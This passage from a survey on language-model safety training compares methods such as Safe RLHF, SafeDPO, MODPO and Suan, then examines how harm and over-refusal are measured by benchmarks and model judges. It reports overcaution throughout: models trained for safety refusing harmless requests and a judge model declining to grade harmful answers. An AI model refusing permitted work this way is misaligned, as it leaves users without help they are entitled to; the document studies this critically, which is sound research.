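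To enforce the limit, the researchers used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty weight that changes during training:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\Big[-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d\big)\Big]$$

Training alternated between updating the model and updating $\lambda$. While the average cost is over the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harmful answers lose more reward. When it is under the limit, $\lambda$ falls and helpfulness counts for more. A multiplier of $\lambda$ corresponds to a helpfulness weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$, so in the example compliance no longer scores highest once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.625, and the bare refusal scores highest above 3.

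This suggests that the multiplier mainly saves the developer from searching for a weight, because a developer who fixed the weight at its final value from the start would be aiming for the same trade-off. Dai and colleagues reported a better balance than with a fixed weight, but this could come from steadier training or from a poor choice of fixed weight.

Researchers applied the method to Alpaca-7B three times, collecting new labels in each round. From the second round, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. Human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and more harmless than Alpaca. But Alpaca had no preference training, so it could probably improve on both aims without trading one for the other.

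*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset with the same kind of labels, gives a reason to train two models. The helpfulness reward did not correlate significantly with the safety label, so training on helpfulness alone would give a developer little control over safety.

Later methods change the limit or how training enforces it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. The method in Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one aim while keeping each of the others above an adjustable threshold, and it can handle more than two aims.

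### Limits and weights without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF needs two scoring models and reinforcement learning, so several groups have tried to get the same effect from DPO. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the adjustable multiplier but replaced reinforcement learning with DPO. SafeDPO is simpler still and builds the limit into the data. It needs pairs ranked by preference, with a label for each answer showing whether it is safe, and handles them as follows:

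- If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, SafeDPO swaps them.
- If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.
- If both are safe, or only the chosen one is, it leaves the pair as it is.

If the pairs rank the three example answers by helpfulness, SafeDPO reverses the two pairs in which compliance wins and keeps the one in which the safe alternative beats the bare refusal. The safe alternative then ranks first, as it did with a minimum harmlessness of 8, but here the limit applies to each answer instead of to the average.

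The loss also demands a bigger gap between safe and unsafe answers. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m - \Delta\,(h_r - h_c)\big)\big]$$

where $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and $\Delta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. If both answers are safe, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which is 0.47 at a margin of 0.5. If the rejected answer is unsafe and $\Delta$ is 2, the loss at the same margin is 1.70, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart for longer. *BSO* (2026) describes this extra margin as a heuristic, since it doesn't follow from the objective that SafeDPO is meant to optimise.

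Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) uses weights instead. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, first train a reward model $r_S$ on the harmlessness preferences. They then train the language model on the helpfulness pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{m - (1-w)\big(r_S(x,y_c) - r_S(x,y_r)\big)}{w}\right)\right]$$

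At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. For lower weights, the loss is lowest when

$$m = w\big(r_H(x,y_c) - r_H(x,y_r)\big) + (1-w)\big(r_S(x,y_c) - r_S(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r_H$ is the helpfulness score implied by the preferences. Take a pair in which compliance is the chosen answer and the safe alternative the rejected one, with the scores from the example. At $w = 0.5$ the best margin is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5. The model therefore learns to favour the safe alternative, even though the label favours compliance.

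Zhou and colleagues used MODPO to train models at a range of weights on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, whose labels also came from humans. The resulting front was at least as good as the one from reinforcement learning with weighted rewards, and took about a third of the computing. In theory the two methods have the same best solutions, so MODPO reduces the computing needed to reach the front but doesn't improve the front itself. It still requires a separate training run for each weight.

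### A new loss

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, address a flaw that SafeDPO shares with DPO, which is that the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. This happened to a marked degree when they trained Gemma 2 with each method. Their own loss, Suan, includes a penalty for this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Suan}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_c,\,y_r\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

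The first part rewards the model for making the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. Because $\tau$ is positive, this reward levels off sooner once the model ranks the pair correctly. The second part is zero when an answer is as likely as it was before training and grows if the answer becomes either more or less likely.

In the earlier worked example, DPO's loss was the same for log-ratios of +2 and −3 as for −1 and −6. With $\beta$ at 0.1, Suan's penalty is about 0.13 for the first pair and 0.24 for the second, so it favours the pair in which the chosen answer has become more likely.

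Cherednichenko and Klypa tested Suan on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They trained each model with SFT on the Alpaca instruction data, then with preference training on about 27,000 human-labelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared Suan with DPO, SafeDPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that trains towards a fixed gap between the two answers. The table averages their results over the eight models. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that look harmful. A language model graded the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 5.

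| Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Helpfulness, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.8 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.0 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.1 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2 |

Suan gave less than half as many harmful answers as IPO, with the same rate of over-refusal and slightly better helpfulness. It refused far fewer harmless requests than DPO but gave more harmful answers in 31 of 32 comparisons across the eight models and four safety tests. The paper's claim of "superior safety alignment" therefore holds only if safety includes avoiding needless refusals. SafeDPO's low rate of harmful answers partly reflects damage to the model, since its version of Gemma 2 scored just 1.7 for helpfulness.

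To show that Suan improves the trade-off between harmful answers and refusals, one would have to weaken DPO until it gave as many harmful answers as Suan, and then compare refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa varied $\beta$ on Llama 3.1 and found that Suan over-refused less and was more helpful at every value, but they didn't match the methods on harmful answers.

The set-up may also have favoured Suan. The researchers chose its settings using some of the same benchmarks as in the final results, but left the other methods at their published defaults. The peak learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every method, 400 times the rate Zephyr's developers used for DPO. Training with LoRA, as here, usually needs a higher rate, but one this high could move a DPO-trained model unusually far from its starting point, which is the problem Suan's penalty corrects.

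### New prompts

Huang and colleagues think the prompts themselves keep the trade-off between helpfulness and safety from improving. They had a model answer safety prompts up to 64 times each and scored the answers for helpfulness. More than 30% of the answers got the lowest score, and drawing 64 answers instead of 16 didn't improve the distribution of scores. If a prompt asks only for something harmful, extra samples won't produce an answer that is both safe and very helpful.

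Their method, multi-objective reward assimilation (MORA), rewrites such prompts so that they also contain a request the model can help with. For instance, a question about picking a neighbour's lock might become one that also asks how to choose a secure lock. It works in five steps:

1. Find prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is low.
2. Have a language model combine each one with a prompt of a different kind, in several versions.
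3. Have the model in training answer each version many times, and keep versions that draw both safe and unsafe answers.
4. Pick the version with the largest difference in helpfulness between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one.
5. Make the best safe answer the chosen one and the worst unsafe answer the rejected one.

The rejected answer is usually both less safe and less helpful, so training on these pairs rarely requires trading one aim for the other. Automatic scorers provide all the labels for the new pairs.

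The researchers trained Llama 3 on UltraFeedback and 5,856 of these examples, which replaced the ordinary safety data. They compared the resulting model with models trained on existing data using several methods. MO-ODPO is another multi-objective version of DPO, and RSDPO-W selects its pairs from a larger set of sampled answers.

| Training | Harmless answers, AdvBench | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
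| SFT only | 47% | 50% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56% | 71% |
| MODPO | 69% | 75% |
| RSDPO-W | 94% | 70% |
| MO-ODPO | 95% | 69% |
| MORA | 97% | 79% |

MORA is better than every other method here on both measures, as we would expect if it improves the trade-off between them. The results also held when training for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence. On Mistral 7B with data from HelpSteer2, another helpfulness dataset, 90% of MORA's answers were harmless and its win rate was 82%, compared with 88% and 67% for the next safest method.

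It is less clear whether the rewritten prompts caused the improvement. MORA also trained the model on new answers that the model itself wrote, and in earlier experiments a model's own answers were better for safety than answers from other sources. When Huang and colleagues ran plain DPO on such answers without rewriting any prompts, 99.5% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, and its win rate was 54%. That test used HelpSteer2 instead of UltraFeedback, so the two win rates aren't comparable.

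Better evidence comes from a test that added up to 5,000 rewritten safety examples to the same 10,000 ordinary ones. The win rate rose steadily to 73%, while at least 97% of answers stayed harmless. But the additions also made the dataset larger, so a fair control would add the same number of unmodified prompts.

Even if the rewriting works, it doesn't change the best possible answer to a purely harmful request. It seems to reduce the other kind of conflict, in which safety training makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, but the researchers measured this only by win rate and did not test for over-refusal.

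### Automated labels for small models

Safe RLHF, MODPO and Suan all used human labels. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic scores could replace human labels for four Gemma, Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They first removed the models' safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, so that any later improvement would come from the researchers' method, Self-MOA.

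Self-MOA trains a model in repeated rounds. In each round, attack models write new harmful prompts based on earlier ones that worked, and the model in training answers each prompt several times. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier, scores the answers for safety, and UltraLM-13B scores them for helpfulness. The more helpful answer in each pair is treated as the chosen one, and a modified MODPO loss incorporates the safety scores. Each model went through five to eight rounds, with about 1,000 pairs per round.

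The researchers set the weights at 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.99 for safety. Dividing by 0.01, as MODPO does, made the updates too large, so they removed the division. But the division gives the helpfulness preferences their small weight. Without it, they count in full, so 0.01 and 0.99 no longer describe the balance between helpfulness and safety.

For comparison, they trained the same models with MODPO on about 70,000 human-labelled examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Automatic evaluators scored both versions, and the differences depended on the type of prompt:

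| Prompts | Self-MOA's safety, compared with human labels | Self-MOA's helpfulness, compared with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 17.1% better | 6.75% worse |
| SALAD-Bench, a broad safety benchmark | 12.3% better | 7.5% better |
| Harmless requests | not reported | 0.71% better |

On harmful requests, Self-MOA seems to strike a safer balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its helpfulness is lower there partly because the scoring counts compliance as helpful. On SALAD-Bench, it scored better on both. Both versions were 4% to 5% less helpful on harmless requests than the models without safety training.

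The safety advantage looks less general in human ratings. Annotators rated the safety of each model's answers to 30 prompts on a five-point scale, with one annotator per answer.

| Model | Self-MOA | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.20 | 2.13 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.30 | 3.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 3.83 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.67 | 3.80 |

Each method scored higher on two models, and Self-MOA's higher average comes entirely from Gemma 2. Without that model, the averages are 3.60 and 3.61. The annotators rated Self-MOA's answers as equally helpful or slightly more helpful on all four models. The results are good evidence that automatic labels can match human ones with far less data, but only weak evidence that they improve the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Unlike the comparison method, Self-MOA also used prompts that targeted each model's current weaknesses, and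 it used the model's own answers. Either difference could matter more than the source of the labels.

### Written rules

A developer can also describe the intended balance in words. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the rules that OpenAI publishes for its own models. It draws sets of 8 to 13 rules and ranks the rules in each set to settle conflicts between them. One language model then plans an attack on the rules, a second writes the prompts and a third responds. A response that a judge finds to break the rules becomes the rejected answer. The model being trained writes the chosen answer with the rules in its prompt.

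They built ten rule sets with 277 to 720 pairs each, at about four cents per pair. They then trained three open-weight assistants separately on each set, using SFT on ordinary instructions as well as DPO. These are the averages over the ten sets, before and after training:

| Model | Compliance with the rules | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests answered, FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.80 | 59% → 52% | 61% → 80% |
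| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 → 0.93 | 51% → 43% | 64% → 81% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 → 0.92 | 49% → 44% | 39% → 59% |

All three models became safer and refused less. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared SpecAlign with four other methods only on rule compliance, where it came first, so we don't know whether it also does better on the trade-off between safety and refusals. They also didn't report how SFT alone affected refusals, and training on harmless instructions could explain some of the drop.

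The safety gains are small relative to the sampling error of the tests. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/59, which suggests test sets of 59 prompts and a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points on each score. On XSTest, another test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests barely changed, from 27.8% before training to 26.9% after.

The choice of rules also affected the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. With one rule set, GPT-oss-20B answered 75% of the harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 49% of the harmful ones. With another, the figures were 44% and 36%. Neither version is better on both measures, so changing the rules can have much the same effect as changing the relative weight of helpfulness and harmlessness in training. People can read and debate rules more easily than a numerical weight, but they can't tell from the text alone which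 trade-off a model will learn.

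## How safety and unnecessary refusal are measured

Most studies so far report how often a model gives harmful answers, and some also report how often it refuses harmless requests. Both figures depend on the prompts and on the judge, usually another language model, that reads the answers. The same model can therefore look safe in one study and unsafe in another.

### Four rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. In a slightly simplified form of the definition in *HarmBench*,

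$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(y_i, b_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the model's answer to the $i$-th of $N$ prompts, $b_i$ is the harmful behaviour the prompt tries to bring out, and $c$ is 1 if the judge finds that behaviour in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The unsafe rate is the same calculation for harmful requests of any kind, including plain ones. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines, and the over-refusal rate is the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

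A model that refuses every request gets the best possible attack success rate and unsafe rate, both 0%, and only its over-refusal rate of 100% shows that it is useless.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 synthetic prompts with answers. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions and different parts of WildJailbreak, then tested it on harmful jailbreak prompts and on harmless prompts written in the same style.

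| Training data | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, with some refusals | 60.4% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| General instructions and harmful prompts | 0.2% | 54.4% | 72.7% |
| General instructions, harmful and harmless prompts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The second model has the lowest (best) attack success rate of the three, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Combined accuracy is the average of the share of harmful prompts a model resisted and the share of harmless prompts it answered. The first two models have similar combined accuracy despite their opposite faults, so reporting the two rates separately is more informative.

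A refusal rate can't be worked out from the rate of unsafe answers. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. A correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a judge that looks only for harm treats them alike. When Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal whenever the harm classifier Llama Guard 2 marked it safe, this method had an F1 score of 64 out of 100 for detecting refusals. A simple search for typical refusal phrases scored 71, and GPT-4 scored 98.

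### The main benchmarks

HarmBench is the test of harmful requests that has come up most often so far. Two alternatives are *SORRY-Bench*, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), and *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons. WildJailbreak has its own test set. XSTest and OR-Bench mainly test over-refusal.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, requested directly or with an attack | The model clearly attempts the behaviour |
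| SORRY-Bench | 440 potentially unsafe requests | The answer gives substantial help with the request |
| AILuminate | 1,200 public prompts on 12 kinds of hazard | The evaluator marks the answer unsafe |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 harmless lookalikes | The model complies with the first kind or refuses the second |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a set of harmful ones | The model refuses the first kind or complies with the second |
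| OR-Bench | Harmless requests that look harmful | The model refuses |

HarmBench's judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that the researchers fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels. It is instructed to count an answer as harmful if it performs the harmful task, even with a warning or in faulty code, but not if it only discusses the task or describes what the code should do. By that standard, the three hacking answers that got the worst possible score in *More is Less* would not have counted as successful attacks. HarmBench also leaves out requests that many people might have good reasons to make.

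SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten requests each, and some categories are more about policy than safety. Five cover advice that a model may not be qualified to give, such as legal advice, which most of the models tested were willing to provide. A model that answered all 50 of those requests and refused everything else would have an unsafe rate of 11%. Xie and colleagues' judge, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, classifies each answer as "fulfillment" or "refusal", and counts any answer that doesn't help with the request as a refusal, even nonsense.

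AILuminate combines several evaluator models and gives grades from Poor to Excellent. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) calculated unofficial AILuminate-style grades by dividing each model's unsafe rate by 3.7%, the rate for a reference standard based on two older open models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had an unsafe rate of 4.5%, about 1.2 times the standard, and got a "Good". VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, had a rate of 5.8%, about 1.6 times the standard, and got a "Fair". A different pair of reference models could have changed both grades.

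Over-refusal also depends on the style of the prompts. In the WildJailbreak experiment, the model trained only on general instructions and harmful prompts refused 10.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 8.8% for the model also trained on harmless prompts. Most of the over-refusal appeared when harmless requests were phrased like jailbreaks, and testing with XSTest alone would have missed it.

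### Final answers and visible reasoning

Companies usually hide the reasoning of closed models, but anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model such as Olmo 3 Think can read its reasoning. The user can therefore see any harmful instructions in the reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal.

Latif and colleagues define three ways to score such a response. Let $y^{\mathrm{tr}}$ be the visible reasoning, $y^{\mathrm{ans}}$ the final answer and $y$ the whole response. Let $a$ be 1 if the response contains a final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h(x,z)$ be 1 if the judge finds that text $z$ gives real help with harmful request $x$. Then

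$$h^{\mathrm{Ans}} = h(x,y^{\mathrm{ans}}), \qquad h^{\mathrm{Any}} = \max\{h(x,y^{\mathrm{tr}}),\; a\,h(x,y^{\mathrm{ans}})\}, \qquad h^{\mathrm{Full}} = h(x,y)$$

"Ans" covers only the final answer. "Any" is unsafe if either part is unsafe, with a separate judgement of each. For "Full", the judge reads the whole response at once. Suppose the user asks for a scam text message:

| Response | Ans | Any | Full |
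|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning drafts the message, and the answer declines | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The reasoning is harmless, and the answer contains the message | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The reasoning drafts the message, and no answer follows | Left out | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The reasoning is harmless, and no answer follows | Left out | Safe | Safe |

The figures in the "Full" column depend on a reliable judge, but the judge's verdicts were sometimes contradictory. Of 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, the judge marked 41 as safe when given the whole response but unsafe when given only the final answer.

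Missing answers can make a model look safer than it is. In one test, VibeThinker-3B often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and it gave a final answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts. The judge marked 140 of those answers unsafe, or 18.3%. Dividing by all 1,200 prompts would have given 11.7%, but that would treat failures to finish as refusals.

A closed model's unsafe rate can also depend on how missing answers are counted. GPT-5.5 returned nothing, or its provider blocked the request, on 211 of the same prompts. Latif and colleagues counted these cases as safe, which gave an unsafe rate of 2.5%, compared with 3.0% for the answers the judge read. A comparison between open and closed models may therefore partly measure the provider's filters.

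### What small tests can show

In Hugging Face's ten-prompt test, the Constitutional AI model gave ten safe answers to ten plain harmful requests. Its true rate of safe answers could still be well below 100%. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of ten safe answers in a row would be $p^{10}$, which is 2.5% when $p$ is 0.69. The exact 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 69% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a common approximation that Latif and colleagues use, starts at 72%. The lower limit rises quickly with more prompts:

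| Prompts, all answered safely | Lowest true rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69.2% |
| 100 | 96.4% |
| 440 | 99.2% |
| 1,200 | 99.7% |

The baseline model gave five safe answers to the same ten requests. Fisher's exact test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if the 15 safe answers were distributed at random among the 20 responses. This p-value is about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Under the jailbreak, one model gave five safe answers and the other gave one. The p-value is about 0.14, so chance could easily explain the difference.

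Fisher's test assumes that each model answered different prompts, but here both answered the same ten. McNemar's test is more suitable because it uses only the prompts on which the models differ. The models differed on five of the plain requests, all in favour of the Constitutional AI model, which gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$. For the jailbreak, the p-value is either 0.13 or 0.22, depending on which prompt the baseline answered safely. The results with a safety instruction also favour the Constitutional AI model, but they reuse the same ten prompts, so they add less evidence than new prompts would.

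Sampling several answers to each prompt helps only up to a point. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the measured unsafe rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{K}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of an unsafe answer to prompt $i$. A larger $K$ shrinks only the second term. If half the prompts always drew an unsafe answer and the other half never did, extra answers would add no information at all.

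A single answer per prompt can be misleading even when the model always picks the most probable next token, which should make its output repeatable. Latif and colleagues tested several versions of VibeThinker-3B this way twice on 200 prompts. One version's unsafe rate was 3 percentage points higher than the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points lower in the second. They think tiny rounding differences probably changed a word early in an answer, which then changed the rest.

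### How far judges agree

Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 answers by hand to find out which automatic judges agree with people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the human label agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. About 70% of the human labels were refusals, so a judge that always said "refusal" would agree about 70% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. The table gives kappa multiplied by 100.

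| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned for SORRY-Bench | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 |
| WildGuard | 60.6 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 52.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 39.0 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 37.3 |

The comparison favours the fine-tuned Mistral because it was trained on labels from the same annotators. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time on HarmBench's own validation set. It may rank lower here partly because its definition of harmful differs and includes failed attempts.

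Safety training can also make a model refuse to act as a judge. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to reason before giving its verdict, its score fell from 39 to −51 because it often declined to judge harmful material. In comparing judges, Latif and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to grade answers about chemical and biological weapons. They excluded those answers, so their rates leave out some of the most serious cases.

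Recent judge models still differ in how many answers they mark unsafe. Given the same answers, Claude Haiku marked about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. Each judge was very consistent when regrading the same answer, so the gap comes mostly from different standards. In more than half of the disagreements that Latif and colleagues examined, only Haiku had marked the answer unsafe, often because the answer was a borderline explanation or a long discussion of a harmful topic.

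They report that the three judges ranked models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But their own example, the unsafe rates of three versions of Olmo 3, shows that the order can still change:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Haiku | GPT | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 67% | 31% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 46% | 41% | 20% |

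Each judge rated a different version the least safe. Large differences between models will probably remain under a different judge, but small ones may not. Rates from different judges can't be compared directly.

The length of the answer also affects these measurements. HarmBench found that changing the number of tokens a model could generate changed the attack success rate by up to 30% with older judges that search for refusal phrases. Its researchers fixed the limit at 512 tokens and trained their classifier to recognise answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Latif and colleagues showed their judge only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long texts, so it could miss harmful content in the middle.

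### Judges that share a source with the training data

GPT-4 was both labeller and grader for Zephyr and Starling, which made their helpfulness scores less convincing. The safety scores from Latif and colleagues have the same problem. Their method for making a reasoning model safer used Claude Opus 4.8 to grade answers during training, and the final test used it again with almost the same instructions.

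HarmBench tries to prevent this by providing two classifiers, one for developing attacks and defences and one only for the final test. The development classifier uses a different base model and half as much training data. Even so, it also made 26 of the test classifier's 41 errors on the validation set. Using a second judge trained on the same labels reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Researchers often use WildGuard to score open models, but its training data can resemble theirs. Rao and colleagues trained it on about 87,000 examples. GPT-4 checked and labelled many of them, and many of the adversarial prompts came from the method that produced WildJailbreak. A model trained on WildJailbreak and graded by WildGuard has therefore learned from much the same kinds of prompts as its grader. Both may handle those prompts well but miss the same harms that the data don't cover.

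The human labels behind these judges are also uncertain. Three people labelled each item in WildGuard's test set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal but only 0.50 on whether it was harmful. Over-refusal may therefore be easier to measure reliably than harm.

### How reward models treat refusals

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The better answer was a refusal for dangerous or offensive requests and a helpful answer for XSTest's harmless prompts. The table shows how often three models scored the better answer higher. The Tülu and Qwen models are assistants trained with DPO, and their log-ratios can be used as reward scores.

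| Model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Harmless requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B | 82.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM 13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |

Qwen usually ranked a refusal higher, even when the request was harmless. UltraRM, which its developers trained partly on UltraFeedback, usually ranked the harmful answer higher. This supports the earlier argument that UltraFeedback's four criteria reward compliance.

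Two released versions of Zephyr provide more direct evidence. According to Lambert and colleagues, they differ only in how the developers filtered UltraFeedback, and the filtering for the second version removed refusals. The first scored 70.0% on the safety pairs and the second 54.1%.

The overall safety score can hide an excessive preference for refusals. The safety section has 740 pairs, and a refusal is the better answer in 490 of them. If every pair counts equally, as in the benchmark's description, a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 66%, well above the second Zephyr's score.

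Lambert and colleagues also tried to prevent reward models from scoring well just by preferring long answers, so they made the better answers about as long as the worse ones or shorter. Style could still mislead the models. In one set of pairs, the worse answer was well written but responded to a slightly different question. Starling's 34-billion-parameter reward model, which had the highest overall score on the benchmark, picked the right answer in only 31% of these pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

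### Safety scores and general capability

Ren and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a higher score may only mean that a model is more capable. When the requests are harmful, a weak model may instead look safe because it fails at the task.

SORRY-Bench counts nonsense replies as refusals, so a model can appear safer when its output is incoherent. When Xie and colleagues wrote the requests in codes such as Morse, most models replied with nonsense, and their unsafe rates fell by about 15 to 68 percentage points. GPT-4o could read some of the codes and complied more often with requests in two of the four. Latif and colleagues raised the randomness of Olmo 3's output until it stopped making sense, and SORRY-Bench's judge then gave it an unsafe rate of 0%.

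HarmBench reduces this problem by counting a model's attempts at a harmful task even when they fail. It found no relationship between model size and attack success within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but attack success differed greatly between families. Training therefore seems to matter more than size, at least on this benchmark.

A model may also have seen the test prompts during training. The SORRY-Bench and AILuminate prompts were public before Qwen3, Olmo 3 and VibeThinker-3B were released, and Latif and colleagues found no published check for overlap between the prompts and any of the three models' training data. A model that had learned to refuse those exact prompts would have a lower unsafe rate, even if it were no safer when users worded their requests differently.

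## What safety training costs in helpfulness

Safety training can make a model less capable or less helpful, a loss known as the alignment tax. The model can lose general ability, such as skill at mathematics, give less useful or less correct answers, or refuse harmless requests. Any of these can happen without the others, so a study that measures only one can miss the tax or exaggerate it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the general performance that safety fine-tuning will "inevitably sacrifice". It cites Lin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Experiments on open models have had more mixed results.

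### General ability in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 with and without its safety data, which made up about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts.

| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| Knowledge, MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| School mathematics, GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Harder mathematics, MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 |
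| Coding, HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| Reading comprehension, DROP | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| Precise instructions, IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chat, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The average score on 11 tests of skills other than safety was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it. The largest loss on any one test was 1.1 points, on MATH. Lambert and colleagues therefore call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the other data, meaning that it changes safety but has little effect on other skills.

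Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made the model better at chat but slightly less safe. Removing it raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2 and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5.

### Exaggerated refusals

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) also found almost no loss of ability, but did find over-refusal. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples. The safety prompts came from people's attempts to provoke an Anthropic model, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, most of which were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the model much less harmful.

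With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the model scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, compared with 77.2% without any. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 33.0%, compared with 30.2%. But it also refused more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, which include questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?", a problem that the other two tests did not detect.

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that look harmful. If the word "shoot" appears only in requests that the model learns to refuse, the word alone predicts a refusal. Contrastive prompts pair a request the model should refuse with a similar one it should answer, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell the two apart.

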